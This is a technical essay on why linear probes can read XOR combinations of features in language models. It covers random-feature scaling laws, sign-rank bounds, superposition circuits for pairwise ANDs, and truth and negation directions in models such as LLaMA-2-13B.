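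Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, worked out what the readout can fit when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions. If the number of neurons lies between n^ℓ and n^(ℓ+1), and is not too close to either, the readout fits the polynomial part of the target up to degree ℓ and essentially nothing else. With well over n neurons but far fewer than n², it can fit only linear functions, so it does no better than a constant guess on a target with no linear part. In simulations with 20 to 100 inputs, a readout of random neurons failed in this way on a simple quadratic function.

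Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved the same law for inputs with entries of ±1, like Roger's, in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. On such inputs, a polynomial of degree k is a weighted sum of XORs of at most k features, so reading XORs of k features takes on the order of nᵏ random neurons. For k = 2, this matches the scaling of the n²/2 estimate. The theorems give only the exponent in the limit of large n, so they can't confirm the factor of ½.

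Mei and colleagues also found that the number of training examples matters in the same way as the number of neurons, and that the smaller of the two sets the limit. Marks fitted probes on 2,400 texts, less than half the number of dimensions. If the rule carries over to that experiment, dataset size was the tighter constraint and would have allowed all the pairwise XORs of slightly under 70 independently varying features, instead of 100.

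When the input consists of exact copies, the calculation above justifies using the number of distinct features in these theorems instead of the input length for the first layer, because a neuron that receives m copies of n features has the same distribution as one that receives n features once. Ghorbani and colleagues raise a similar point about data that lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace. They write that one might hope the smaller dimension is what counts, even when the random weights point in all directions, but they do not state this as a theorem.

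These limits are only a loose guide to trained language models, for two reasons. First, the theorems measure squared error, while a probe only has to get the sign right. If a readout explains a fraction R² of the variance in a ±1 target, thresholding it at zero gives an error rate of at most 1 − R², but even a poor fit can have the right sign most of the time. Second, the limits apply to random neurons. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a network with suitable weights can approximate both their quadratic target and a cubic one with only about n neurons. Training could therefore make particular XORs readable with far fewer neurons than a random layer would need.

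### Does an incidental XOR fade as it involves more features?

Shah's decay postulate is that incidental XORs are weaker when they combine a larger number of basic features. Shah offered it as a natural guess to explain why a network might have readable XORs of two features without having all 2ⁿ XORs of n features. We can check the postulate for random networks.

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, studied infinitely wide random networks. On ±1 inputs, such a network computes a sum of products of features, with random coefficients. They proved that the expected square of a coefficient depends only on the number of features in the product, and that for products of k features it falls at least as fast as 1/nᵏ as n grows. Each additional feature therefore divides the typical coefficient by something proportional to √n. The factor of 0.8/√n between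 a feature and a pairwise product is the first step of this decline.

The postulate is correct for individual XORs in a wide random network with many inputs, but not for all the XORs of a given order taken together. There are roughly nᵏ/k! products of k of the n features, and each one's share of the variance shrinks roughly as 1/nᵏ, so their total share stays about the same as n grows. Pairwise products make up about 23% of a ReLU's variance whether there are 50 features or 5,000.

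The decline also depends on the network. For every number of inputs, Yang and Salman proved only that the squared coefficients never rise from one even order to the next, or from one odd order to the next. In a 32-layer network with seven inputs, large weights, no biases and an S-shaped activation function called erf, they found that the XORs of three, five and seven features were exactly as strong as the single features. XORs of two features were absent because erf is symmetric about zero, so its average curvature is zero and the pairwise term vanishes.

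Yang and Salman computed the share of the variance at each order for ReLU networks with 128 inputs and between 1 and 128 hidden layers. Higher orders had their largest share at greater depths, and each order's share declined beyond the depth where it peaked. A deep network can therefore give high-order XORs a larger share of the variance than the calculation for a single neuron suggests.

Without noise, a probe can read even a faint XOR by amplifying its small component. In Roger's setup, the number of dimensions limits what a probe can read. The table extends the counting estimate to XORs of three features. Its dimension counts include the dimensions for the basic features, and the numbers of copies are rounded up.

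| Features | Dimensions for all pairs | Copies of each feature | Dimensions for all pairs and triples | Copies of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 6 | 175 | 18 |
| 31 | 496 | 16 | 4,991 | 161 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 51 | 166,750 | 1,668 |

A stream of 5,120 dimensions has room for every XOR of up to three features if only 31 features vary, but only for the XORs of pairs if 100 vary. Whether incidental XORs stop at pairs therefore depends partly on how varied the data are. If three-way XORs were readable on a very narrow dataset, that would not count against an incidental explanation.

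### The missing third order

A single layer of ReLU neurons without biases is a misleading test of the postulate. For a neuron with input u, the output max(u, 0) equals u/2 + |u|/2. If every feature changes sign, u does too, but |u| stays the same. A product of an odd number of features also changes sign, so |u| cannot contain one. The u/2 term contains only single features. The layer therefore produces XORs of two, four and six features but none of three or five, and no number of copies will make a three-way XOR readable.

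In such a network, three-way XORs are missing entirely but four-way XORs are present, so an experimenter who compared only pairs with triples might mistake the gap for the decay that Shah predicted. Yang and Salman have to treat even and odd orders separately for the same reason. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided the problem in their simulations by shifting the ReLU's threshold to 0.5, and Mei and colleagues note that almost any nonzero shift will do. One remark in the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues is wrong to give the missing terms as the even ones, because the same paper describes the unshifted ReLU as a linear function plus an even one.

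Deeper networks close this gap. The first layer's output includes |u|, whose positive average acts as a bias for the second layer's neurons. Their inputs mix this bias with the basic features that the skip connections carry forward, which produces three-way products. Roger's network had ten layers, so it should have contained these products, though more weakly than the pairs, but Roger did not report looking for them.

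### A ceiling on XORs of every order

Forster's theorem limits LLaMA-2-13B to 24 features if linear probes are to read all of their XORs without error. This limit applies whether the activations arose through training or by chance.

Consider a table with one row for each of the 2ⁿ XORs of n features (counting the constant) and one column for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of those features. Each entry is +1 or −1, depending on the XOR's value for that combination. If linear probes read every XOR without error, each probe's score w·h + c on each combination has the same sign as the corresponding entry. Each score is the inner product of (w, c) and (h, 1), which have d + 1 entries each, so the table of scores has rank at most d + 1.

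The smallest possible rank of a table with given signs is called its sign rank. Forster showed that the sign rank of a square table of signs is at least its side length divided by its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. The rows of the XOR table are perpendicular to each other and all have length √(2ⁿ), so it stretches every vector by exactly that factor. The sign rank is then at least 2ⁿ/√(2ⁿ) = 2^(n/2), and therefore

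d + 1 ≥ 2^(n/2).

The bound is much lower than the 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions that the counting estimate would require for all XORs, because the readout only has to get each XOR's sign right, not its exact value. For example, three of the four combinations of a and b can be placed at the corners of a triangle and the fourth at its centre. Each of a, b and a⊕b divides these points into two pairs, and a straight line can separate the pairs because one of them always consists of the centre and a corner. All three features are therefore readable in two dimensions instead of three. However, no line can separate the centre from all three corners, so if the centre is the combination where a and b are both false, their OR is no longer readable.

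*Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) gives a construction that repeats this trick for each pair of features, producing an arrangement of rank 3^(n/2) for even n. That fits 14 features into 5,120 dimensions, so the true maximum for error-free probes is between 14 and 24. Random layers don't tend to produce such an arrangement, so the counting estimate of 12 is more realistic for them.

Probes that are allowed some errors could need far fewer dimensions. Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, studied a version of sign rank that lets each readout be wrong on a small fraction ε of cases. For the XOR table, they proved that the required dimension grows at least in proportion to n and is at most n raised to a power of order √n·log(1/ε), which is far below 2^(n/2) for large n. The upper bound helps only for large n. At n = 24, even n^√n is about 6 million,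 so the theorem doesn't establish whether tolerating errors would allow a 25th feature in LLaMA-2-13B.

### Why the shuffled network does not refute this account

Marks's control seems to be a counterexample to the claim that random nonlinear layers make XORs readable. Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which left the model as wide, deep and nonlinear as before. The features has_alice and has_not were still readable in the shuffled model, but their XOR was not.

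The formula for features of unequal strength suggests an answer. An XOR's strength depends on the product of its two features' shares of the variance in a neuron's input, so the XOR can become too weak to read while both features remain readable. Suppose, for illustration, that each feature's share is 1/10 in the trained model. With 5,120 dimensions, the ratio of signal to interference is then about 10, and a probe should be almost perfect. If shuffling cuts each share to 1/200, the ratio drops to about ½, and a probe would be right about 69% of the time, below the 75% baseline.

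There is some reason to expect such a drop. The probes read the activations at the final full stop, and information about "Alice" and "not" can get there only through attention heads. In a trained model, many heads and MLP layers might pass on the same information, so that it makes up a large share of the residual stream. Shuffled heads do not systematically favor any word, so "Alice" becomes one word among a dozen, several of which vary from one statement to the next. Shuffling would thus destroy learned redundancy as well as any learned circuit for computing XORs.

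This would reconcile the account with the control result, but it isn't evidence that the account is true. Marks didn't report how strongly, or along how many directions, either network represented the two features. If redundancy explains the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B, that redundancy must come from training, because the shuffled network had everything else the account requires.

The account describes what random weights do to redundant features, but the later layers of a trained model don't have random weights, and the control cannot address this difference. Training might have strengthened the product terms where they helped prediction, or removed them where they interfered with something else. Roger's experiment shows that XORs can appear without such pressure, given enough copies of the features, but it doesn't show whether a trained layer produces more or fewer XORs than a random one.

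## XORs as a side effect of interference and of useful computation

Unlike a random layer, a trained layer moves and combines features in ways that help the network predict text. This computation could also produce XORs, even if training never rewarded them.

### When one feature changes the computation of another

A commenter named Hoagy responded to Marks's results by suggesting that the network never computes the XOR as a separate step. Instead, it computes both a and b, but computes a slightly differently when b is present. If the difference is systematic, a probe with thousands of dimensions can find it. On this account, the interaction vector Δ isn't zero because the network uses some of the same parts for both features. Hoagy expected this because a network that tolerates slightly messy features can fit more computation into its layers than one that keeps every feature independent.

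Attention heads are one place where this could happen. A head scores each token, then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The resulting attention weights add up to 1, so adding a token reduces the weights on the others. Suppose the exponentiated scores are 2 for "Alice", 2 for "not" and 8 in total for the other tokens. The weight on "Alice" is then 2/10 = 0.20 in a statement without "not" and 2/12 ≈ 0.17 in a statement with it, so the head passes on less information about "Alice" when the statement is negated.

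But competition within a single head can't make an XOR readable by a linear probe if each token's score and vector don't depend on the other tokens. The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors divided by the sum of the weights, so the probe's score is a linear function of a and b divided by a positive number. The division doesn't change the sign, and no linear function of a and b is positive exactly when their XOR is true.

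A second head removes this obstacle if it divides its attention differently and writes in a different direction. Suppose it attends to "Alice" and ignores "not". A probe can use the second head's output to work out how much the first head should have passed on about "Alice", then subtract what it did pass on. The remainder is 0.03 when both words are present and zero otherwise. This is a AND b up to scale, which is enough for the probe to read a⊕b. Hoagy's version of the hypothesis had a sizeable number of redundant heads carrying each feature, and it seems to need more than one.

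Hoagy was less sure how the interference would work in MLP layers, but expected neurons that respond to both features to saturate. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b), switching a on changes its output from 1 to 0 when b is off, but has no effect when b is on because the output is already 0.

### Normalisation

A step that treats all features alike can still make them interact. In most language models, every attention and MLP layer first rescales its copy of the residual stream to a fixed length. Suppose the stream has a constant component of 3, a component of 1 when feature a is present, and another component of 1 when feature b is present, all perpendicular. Adding b makes the vector longer, so if each vector is divided by its length, a's component is about 0.32 without b and 0.30 with it.

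| a | b | Before | Length | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 3) | 3.162 | (0.316, 0, 0.949) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 3) | 3.162 | (0, 0.316, 0.949) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 3) | 3.317 | (0.302, 0.302, 0.905) |

Before the division, the features add, so Δ is zero. After it, Δ is about (−0.0147, −0.0147, 0.0072). Most of Δ lies in the span of dₐ and d_b, the average effects of the two features, and that part is too small to make XOR separable. But a component of about 0.0024 lies outside the span, so the four points are no longer in one plane and a probe can separate the XOR.

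The probe in effect measures the original length. Turning on one feature increases that length by 0.162, but turning on the other as well adds only 0.154, so the length isn't a linear function of a and b.

The two XOR classes end up only 0.0012 apart, while switching on a moves the vector by 0.31. If the constant component is 6 instead of 3, the XOR component becomes about seven times smaller relative to the effect of a. One normalisation step therefore adds a noticeable XOR component only when a and b make up a large part of the vector, though the activations at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B come after many such steps.

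Hoagy concluded that a's direction should be similar whether or not b is present, which would leave the XOR classes close together. Asked about Pythia-70m, Hoagy predicted only that XOR probes would exceed 50% accuracy. The probes failed to beat 75% in nearly all of that model's layers, which is compatible with this prediction because a weak interaction could give any accuracy between 50% and 75%.

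Marks's near-perfect probes are harder to explain with this hypothesis, because a weak interaction can produce such accuracy only if the scatter is even weaker. This is possible for short statements that all have the same form, but nobody appears to have measured how much interaction the individual heads and neurons of LLaMA-2-13B contribute. The shuffled network is also hard to explain, since it too has softmax, normalisation and neurons, though "Alice" and "not" presumably compete less in heads that favour no particular word.

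### Adding up many weak signals

Marks gave the most weight to a different explanation, that XORs are a side effect of computing useful combinations of features. For example, if a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan", a model has good reason to compute a AND b, since that identifies a famous person, and to store the result along a separate direction. A probe can then read the XOR as a + b − 2(a AND b), even though the model has no use for the XOR.

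"Alice" and "not" do not together identify a particular person. But the model computes many features for other uses, and some may be slightly more common when a and b are both true than their separate relations to a and b would predict. A feature for "a woman is contradicting someone" might be one example. No single feature of this kind would reveal the XOR, but a probe could recover it by adding them all up. The explanation also works if the features correlate with a OR b, or with most other Boolean functions of the two. Marks's control does not count against this explanation, because the control destroyed useful computation.

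To estimate how many features the probe would need, suppose each is on in about half the texts and is 5 percentage points more likely to be on when a and b are both true than their separate effects imply. The average of N such features, rescaled to estimate a AND b, has a standard error of 0.5/(0.05√N) = 10/√N if their errors are independent. The formula for XOR doubles this to 20/√N, and the threshold is ½ away from either answer. Even if the probe reads a and b perfectly, it needs 6,400 features to be 97.7% accurate, which is more than the 5,120 dimensions of the stream. If the excess is 20 percentage points instead of 5, 400 features are enough.

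Marks argued that near-perfect XOR probes would require either many suitable features or a few with very little noise, and that both would be surprising for a and b chosen more or less at random. It is unclear why many features would correlate strongly with a XOR b but only weakly with a and b individually. One reader pointed out that any Boolean function that isn't a linear function of a and b would work in place of XOR. Marks replied that it is no clearer why the model would compute some other function of two arbitrary features.

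The explanation looks weakest for has_true⊕has_banana, since it is hard to name even one useful feature that tracks the combination, let alone 400. It is more believable for has_alice⊕has_not, where the texts at least resemble things people say.

### Computing every pair at once

The calculation changes if one set of neurons computes many combinations at once. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, posed this as a problem called universal AND. A layer receives n true-or-false features, of which at most s are on at a time, and must make the AND of every pair linearly readable. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes about n²/2 neurons.

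Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron turns on when at least two features in its subset are on. To read x₁ AND x₂, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. With 10,000 neurons, each connected to a tenth of the features, about 100 are connected to both x₁ and x₂. If only x₁ and x₂ are on, all of these neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If x₁ and a third feature are on but x₂ is off, only the 10 or so neurons also connected to the third feature output 1, so the average is about 0.1 instead of the correct 0.

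These errors depend mainly on how many features are on. The total number of features hardly affects them, and does so only because having more pairs makes it more likely that some pair shares unusually many neurons with a third feature. For a fixed s and a fixed error, the number of neurons therefore has to grow only as a power of log n, but the power is large. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the base-2 logarithm of a million, raised to the eighth power, is about 25 billion, so the theorem has little bearing on layers of realistic size.

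A second theorem matters more for the question of unused XORs. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer with entirely random, normally distributed weights and no bias also makes all the ANDs readable. The readout for a pair of features adds the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only x₁ is on and the weights have standard deviation 1, both groups of neurons output 0.40 on average, so they cancel. If both features are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel, so the averages are 0.80 and 0.33. The difference, suitably rescaled, is the AND. With N neurons, the error is about 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

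This is the sparse counterpart of the earlier n²/2 estimate for dense features. The single features are also readable, so every pairwise XOR is too. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain Marks's results. They conclude that a successful probe is not strong evidence that a model uses a concept, even if the probe's direction explains, for example, 80% of the variance.

The theorem requires the number of active features to stay small. The paper leaves open whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

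### Separable or accurately readable

Hänni and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "linearly represented". In the weaker sense, some direction gives every positive example a higher score than every negative one, even if only slightly. In the stronger sense, a linear readout gives the feature's value, 0 or 1, to within a small error ε on every input, so the scores within each class must vary little compared with the gap between the classes.

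The stronger property lets a network use the features in further computation. If a layer can read two features to within a small error, two neurons can extract them, and the next layer has access to their AND and OR. If the features are merely separable, there may be no MLP layer that makes their AND separable.

The normalisation example shows how an XOR can satisfy one definition without the other. With no noise, it satisfies both, because a readout can multiply the gap of 0.0012 by about 800 to get 0 and 1. But if there is noise with a standard deviation of 0.0006 along that direction, the same multiplication raises it to about 0.5. A probe would still be right about 84% of the time, but any neuron that used the XOR as an input would receive a very noisy value.

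Marks's experiments measured accuracy, which is closer to the weaker property. Perfect accuracy on 600 test texts is possible even with a small margin, and it doesn't show that the next layer could use the XOR reliably on other kinds of text.

### A trained circuit with a readable XOR

Adam Newgas trained a small network on universal AND to see whether gradient descent finds the construction. The network in *Compressed Computation* typically had 100 inputs, exactly three of them on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear readout was trained to output the AND of every pair of inputs. Training minimised squared error, weighted so that the cases with neither, one or both inputs of a pair on counted equally.

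It found a different circuit. In the sparse construction most weights are zero, but here every neuron responded to every input, and each of its weights took one of two values. Typical values were 0.1, for about three quarters of the weights, and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons therefore fall into four classes:

- A has the positive weight on both inputs (9/16 of the neurons).
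- B1 has the positive weight on v₁ and the negative one on v₂ (3/16).
- B2 has the negative weight on v₁ and the positive one on v₂ (3/16).
- C has the negative weight on both (1/16; the paper misprints this share as equal to that of B1).

With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, the classes give these outputs:

| v₁ | v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
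| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let A, B1, B2 and C now stand for the average outputs of the classes. The trained readout for AND is close to 4(A + C − B1 − B2), which gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 in the last row and 0 in the others. The XOR is

(20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C.

In the first row this is (20/3)(0.10) − (40/3)(0.05) = 0. In the two middle rows it is (20/3)(0.15) = 1, and in the last row all three classes are silent. The paper also prints a formula for v₁ alone, 4A − 4B1 + (8/3)B2 − (8/3)C, but this gives 0 when only v₁ is on and 1 when only v₂ is on, so it is the formula for v₂. Exchanging B1 and B2 corrects it:

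v₁ = 4A − 4B2 + (8/3)B1 − (8/3)C.

The four columns of outputs are linearly independent, so any function of v₁ and v₂ can be written as a weighted sum of them. This includes XOR, even though training rewarded only ANDs. Reading out XOR requires larger weights than reading out a basic feature, but no additional neurons.

The table leaves out the third active input, which adds noise to every neuron. The readout reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons, and Newgas estimates that the variance of the result is proportional to s²/N, so it rises quickly with the number of active inputs. With about ten or more active inputs, training began to favour poorer solutions. In some of these, the output was just 0.4(v₁ + v₂), which contains no AND.

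In this experiment, the AND of every pair of inputs was useful. "Alice" and "not" presumably have no useful AND. A forum version, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, extends the argument to such pairs. Suppose a layer has to compute ANDs within each of two separate groups of inputs. Averaging over more neurons reduces the noise, so it may help to use all the neurons for both groups. An input from the first group and one from the second then also divide the neurons into four classes, so their XOR can be read from the layer even though no task connects them.

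Newgas did not test this and listed training on a subset of the pairs as future work, but a related result makes it plausible. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the error was worse by only a constant factor and the pattern of readout weights was similar. Training therefore did not have to arrange the first-layer weights specially for each pair. It could still learn to keep the two groups apart if interference between them increased the error enough.

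### Does training find shared circuits?

Researchers have disagreed about whether networks learn to share neurons in this way. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues trained a network in 2025 to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. The network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the others, which looked like evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

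*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to a flaw in the set-up. The network had a skip connection around the neurons and stored its inputs along random directions that were not quite perpendicular. Together these changed the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs slightly. The advantage grew and shrank with the size of M and disappeared when the researchers removed M, which showed that it came from the linear mixing.

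Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the skip connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a solution that learns only half. The fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, so ignoring some features is no longer a good way to reduce the loss. Every exponent they tried above 2, starting at 2.5, had the same effect.

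In the resulting network, each feature has its own code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. To check that the code identifies the feature, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons in another feature's code. In every pair they tried, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature.

This network is useful for judging the interference hypothesis because its task involves no logic between features. The paper doesn't report a search for XORs, but its average weights, 0.34 on a feature's own neurons and −0.02 on the others, imply some. If two features are each either 0 or 1, a neuron that belongs only to the first feature's code outputs 0.34 when that feature is on alone and 0.32 when both are on. When only the second is on, the neuron's input is −0.02, which the ReLU turns into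 zero. The first feature therefore has a slightly smaller effect when the second is present, as Hoagy proposed.

If the two codes share no neurons, this interaction lies within the span of dₐ and d_b, so the XOR can't be read. If the codes have five neurons each and share one, the interaction's component outside the span is about 5% as long as the effect of either feature. Two features in this network share about half a neuron on average, so XORs should be readable for many pairs but not all, as long as little else is active. This prediction is based on the weights, and a probe could easily test it.

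In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found that small networks trained on Boolean formulas learned to assign a group of neurons to each AND in the formula. Every neuron in the group receives both inputs of that AND and computes it. Unrelated inputs share neurons only where two groups overlap, so this kind of circuit should produce fewer incidental XORs than Newgas's, in which every neuron receives every input.

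The circuit that training finds evidently depends on the task and the loss. Raising the error to a power above 2 isn't always necessary to get a shared circuit, since Newgas obtained one with squared error, though with extra weight on the rare cases. Language models train on a different loss, next-token cross-entropy, and none of these experiments shows which type of circuit that loss favours.

### Why readable functions are cheap

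The number of readable combinations seemed alarming to Marks partly because each one appeared to take up some of the model's capacity. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a lower bound that helps show why a combination need not take up capacity.

Suppose a network with a fixed architecture must be able to compute any list of M pairwise ANDs in the order given, and only its weights can depend on the list. The same ANDs can be put in M! orders, and each order requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(M!) bits. This is roughly M log M, or about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. A layer with N neurons that reads from N others has N² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, N must be at least proportional to √(M log M). At 8 bits per weight and with a single such layer, a million ANDs need about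 1,500 neurons. Adler and Shavit prove that a bound of the same form holds even if the network may make errors on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, and they give a construction that comes close to it.

Storing which of M sparse features are on takes a number of neurons proportional to log M. Universal AND makes the AND of every pair readable, and it also takes far fewer neurons than the lower bound. Adler and Shavit attribute this to the fact that its inputs and outputs do not have to share dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that the version with overlapping inputs falls below the bound as well, and they point to a difference in the task. Universal AND always computes the same collection of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones someone wants. The bound applies to a network that must be able to compute any requested list of ANDs, and one particular list may take far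 fewer neurons.

Separate threshold units can also read many ANDs from a single stored vector with relatively few dimensions. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions the vector needs for the ANDs of all pairs to be correct. For a million features with ten on at a time, their leading-order formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, depending on how one counts errors and sets the thresholds. That is enough for about 500 billion ANDs, but each has its own unit, and the weights of that unit determine what it computes.

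A linear probe is like one of those units. The experimenter labels the texts by has_alice⊕has_not, and fitting the probe to those labels selects one of the many functions available from the layer. The network did not have to store that choice. But for a later layer to use the XOR, its own weights must select it accurately enough that the result is still usable after the next computation.

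## Reasons a network might compute many combinations because they are useful

If later layers often select combinations of features and compute with them, training should favor keeping those combinations. According to the utility explanation, this happens often enough that networks learn to combine features widely, even in pairs with no evident use.

### What one extra direction provides

Suppose the activations contain a, b and a⊕b along independent directions, each worth 0 or 1, and a later layer needs some Boolean function f of a and b. Write f₁₀ for its value when a is true and b is false, and likewise for the other three cases. Then

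f = f₀₀ + k₁a + k₂b + k₃(a⊕b), where

k₁ = ½(f₁₀ + f₁₁ − f₀₁ − f₀₀),

k₂ = ½(f₀₁ + f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₀),

k₃ = ½(f₁₀ + f₀₁ − f₁₁ − f₀₀).

Substituting the four cases confirms this. For example, "a but not b" is ½(a − b + a⊕b). The later layer needs only the right weights to compute any of the sixteen functions from the same three directions. With a and b alone, a threshold can separate fourteen of the sixteen, but a weighted sum exactly equals only six: a, b, their negations and the two constants. Exact values matter when a layer has to compute something further from them.

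The later layer could also compute the XOR itself, since ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) equals a⊕b, but the extra direction saves that step. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so saving one can help when an answer depends on a long chain of computation.

A separate direction for AND would make the same sixteen functions readable as one for XOR. The utility explanation therefore predicts only that the network computes some nonlinear combination of a and b, not XOR in particular. A probe for XOR would detect any such combination.

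### Which pairs are useless?

Shah replied to Marks that people are poor judges of what helps to predict the next word, and that routinely combining features with "not" could be useful overall. This makes has_true⊕has_banana the better example of a useless XOR.

One of Marks's own examples supports Shah's first point. In it, a film review is followed by the sentence "The sentiment of this review is positive" or the same sentence ending in "negative". If the review contains "great", the sentence is probably correct when it ends in "positive", and if the review doesn't, the sentence is more likely to be correct when it ends in "negative". The XOR of "contains great" and "ends in positive" therefore helps predict whether the sentence is correct, although the pair looks arbitrary out of context. Marks suspected that small models, which may not really understand such prompts, could use clues like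 this instead.

One could extend the argument to "true" and "banana". Whether an answer of "true" is right depends on the XOR of the answer and the content of the claim, so a habit of combining "true" with everything nearby might also be useful. Neither Marks nor Shah argued this, but it shows a weakness in Shah's reply, because the utility explanation can fit any XOR if one assumes enough habits. The explanation is testable only when it specifies a particular habit, and researchers have studied negation the most.

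### Negation and the two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied how language models represent the truth of simple statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" and their negations. They modelled the activation at a statement's last token as

μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and μ is the mean for statements of the same topic and polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whether or not the statement contains "not". The vector t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but its direction is reversed for statements that contain "not".

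The researchers evaluated each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher along it than a randomly chosen false one. On held-out topics in LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, meaning that false negated statements almost always scored higher than true ones. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma and Mistral families and in LLaMA-2-13B, the model family and size that Marks used.

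The product τp is the XOR of truth and negation in ±1 form, and t_P is a quarter of the interaction vector between them, up to sign. This XOR, Marks's has_not⊕label, has a natural meaning because it records whether the city really is in the country. Truth is also the XOR of has_not⊕label and negation, so either truth or has_not⊕label could be the basic feature.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured t_G and t_P at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in their Llama model, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant and t_P's share fell. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage.

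Their early probes, trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10, had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. They interpret these probes as detecting mainly a sentence's polarity, but a probe that detected only polarity would give true and false negated statements the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 suggests that the probes detected whether the city is in the country. The model therefore seems to retrieve that fact first and combine it with "not" later. If so, truth is the derived feature here, and t_G is the direction of a useful XOR.

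### Do models use these XORs?

Bürger and colleagues did not intervene on either direction but suggested doing so as future work. No one appears to have published an intervention on t_P. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) steered a model along other truth directions, found by a different method. Most directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more truthful, while the general ones made it less truthful. An accurate probe for truth therefore doesn't necessarily identify a direction that improves a model's answers.

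Comparing probes with models' answers gives more direct evidence about the XOR of "the city is in the country" and "not". Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether negated statements about cities were true, and trained probes on the models' activations. The table shows results for "base" models, which have learned only to predict text, and for versions trained further to act as assistants. The score d′ measures how many standard deviations separate true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, a negative score means the order is reversed, and 4.54 is perfect on these data.

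| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

In the first two base models, a probe could read the truth of every negated statement, but the models' answers either barely reflected it or reversed it. In both models, a probe trained on affirmative statements also ranked false negated statements above true ones. The answers may therefore have reflected whether the city and country belong together, although Laubrock did not test this statement by statement. So even an XOR with an obvious use can be readable in a model whose answers don't use it. The base models might still have used it for something else, such as predicting ordinary text.

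Further training corrected the two models' answers in different ways. Laubrock copied activations from each fine-tuned model into its base model. In OLMo 2, copying activations at the statement's tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so training had changed how the model represented the statement. In Apertus, copying at the statement's tokens transferred at most 23% at any layer, and most of the change occurred at the tokens after the statement.

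In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) report an intervention that provides stronger evidence that models use an XOR. They gave Qwen3-8B and the smaller Phi-4 Mini an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to say whether the claim must be true, must be false, or is undetermined. When the two sentences describe the same event, the answer depends on whether exactly one of them contains a negation, which is an XOR.

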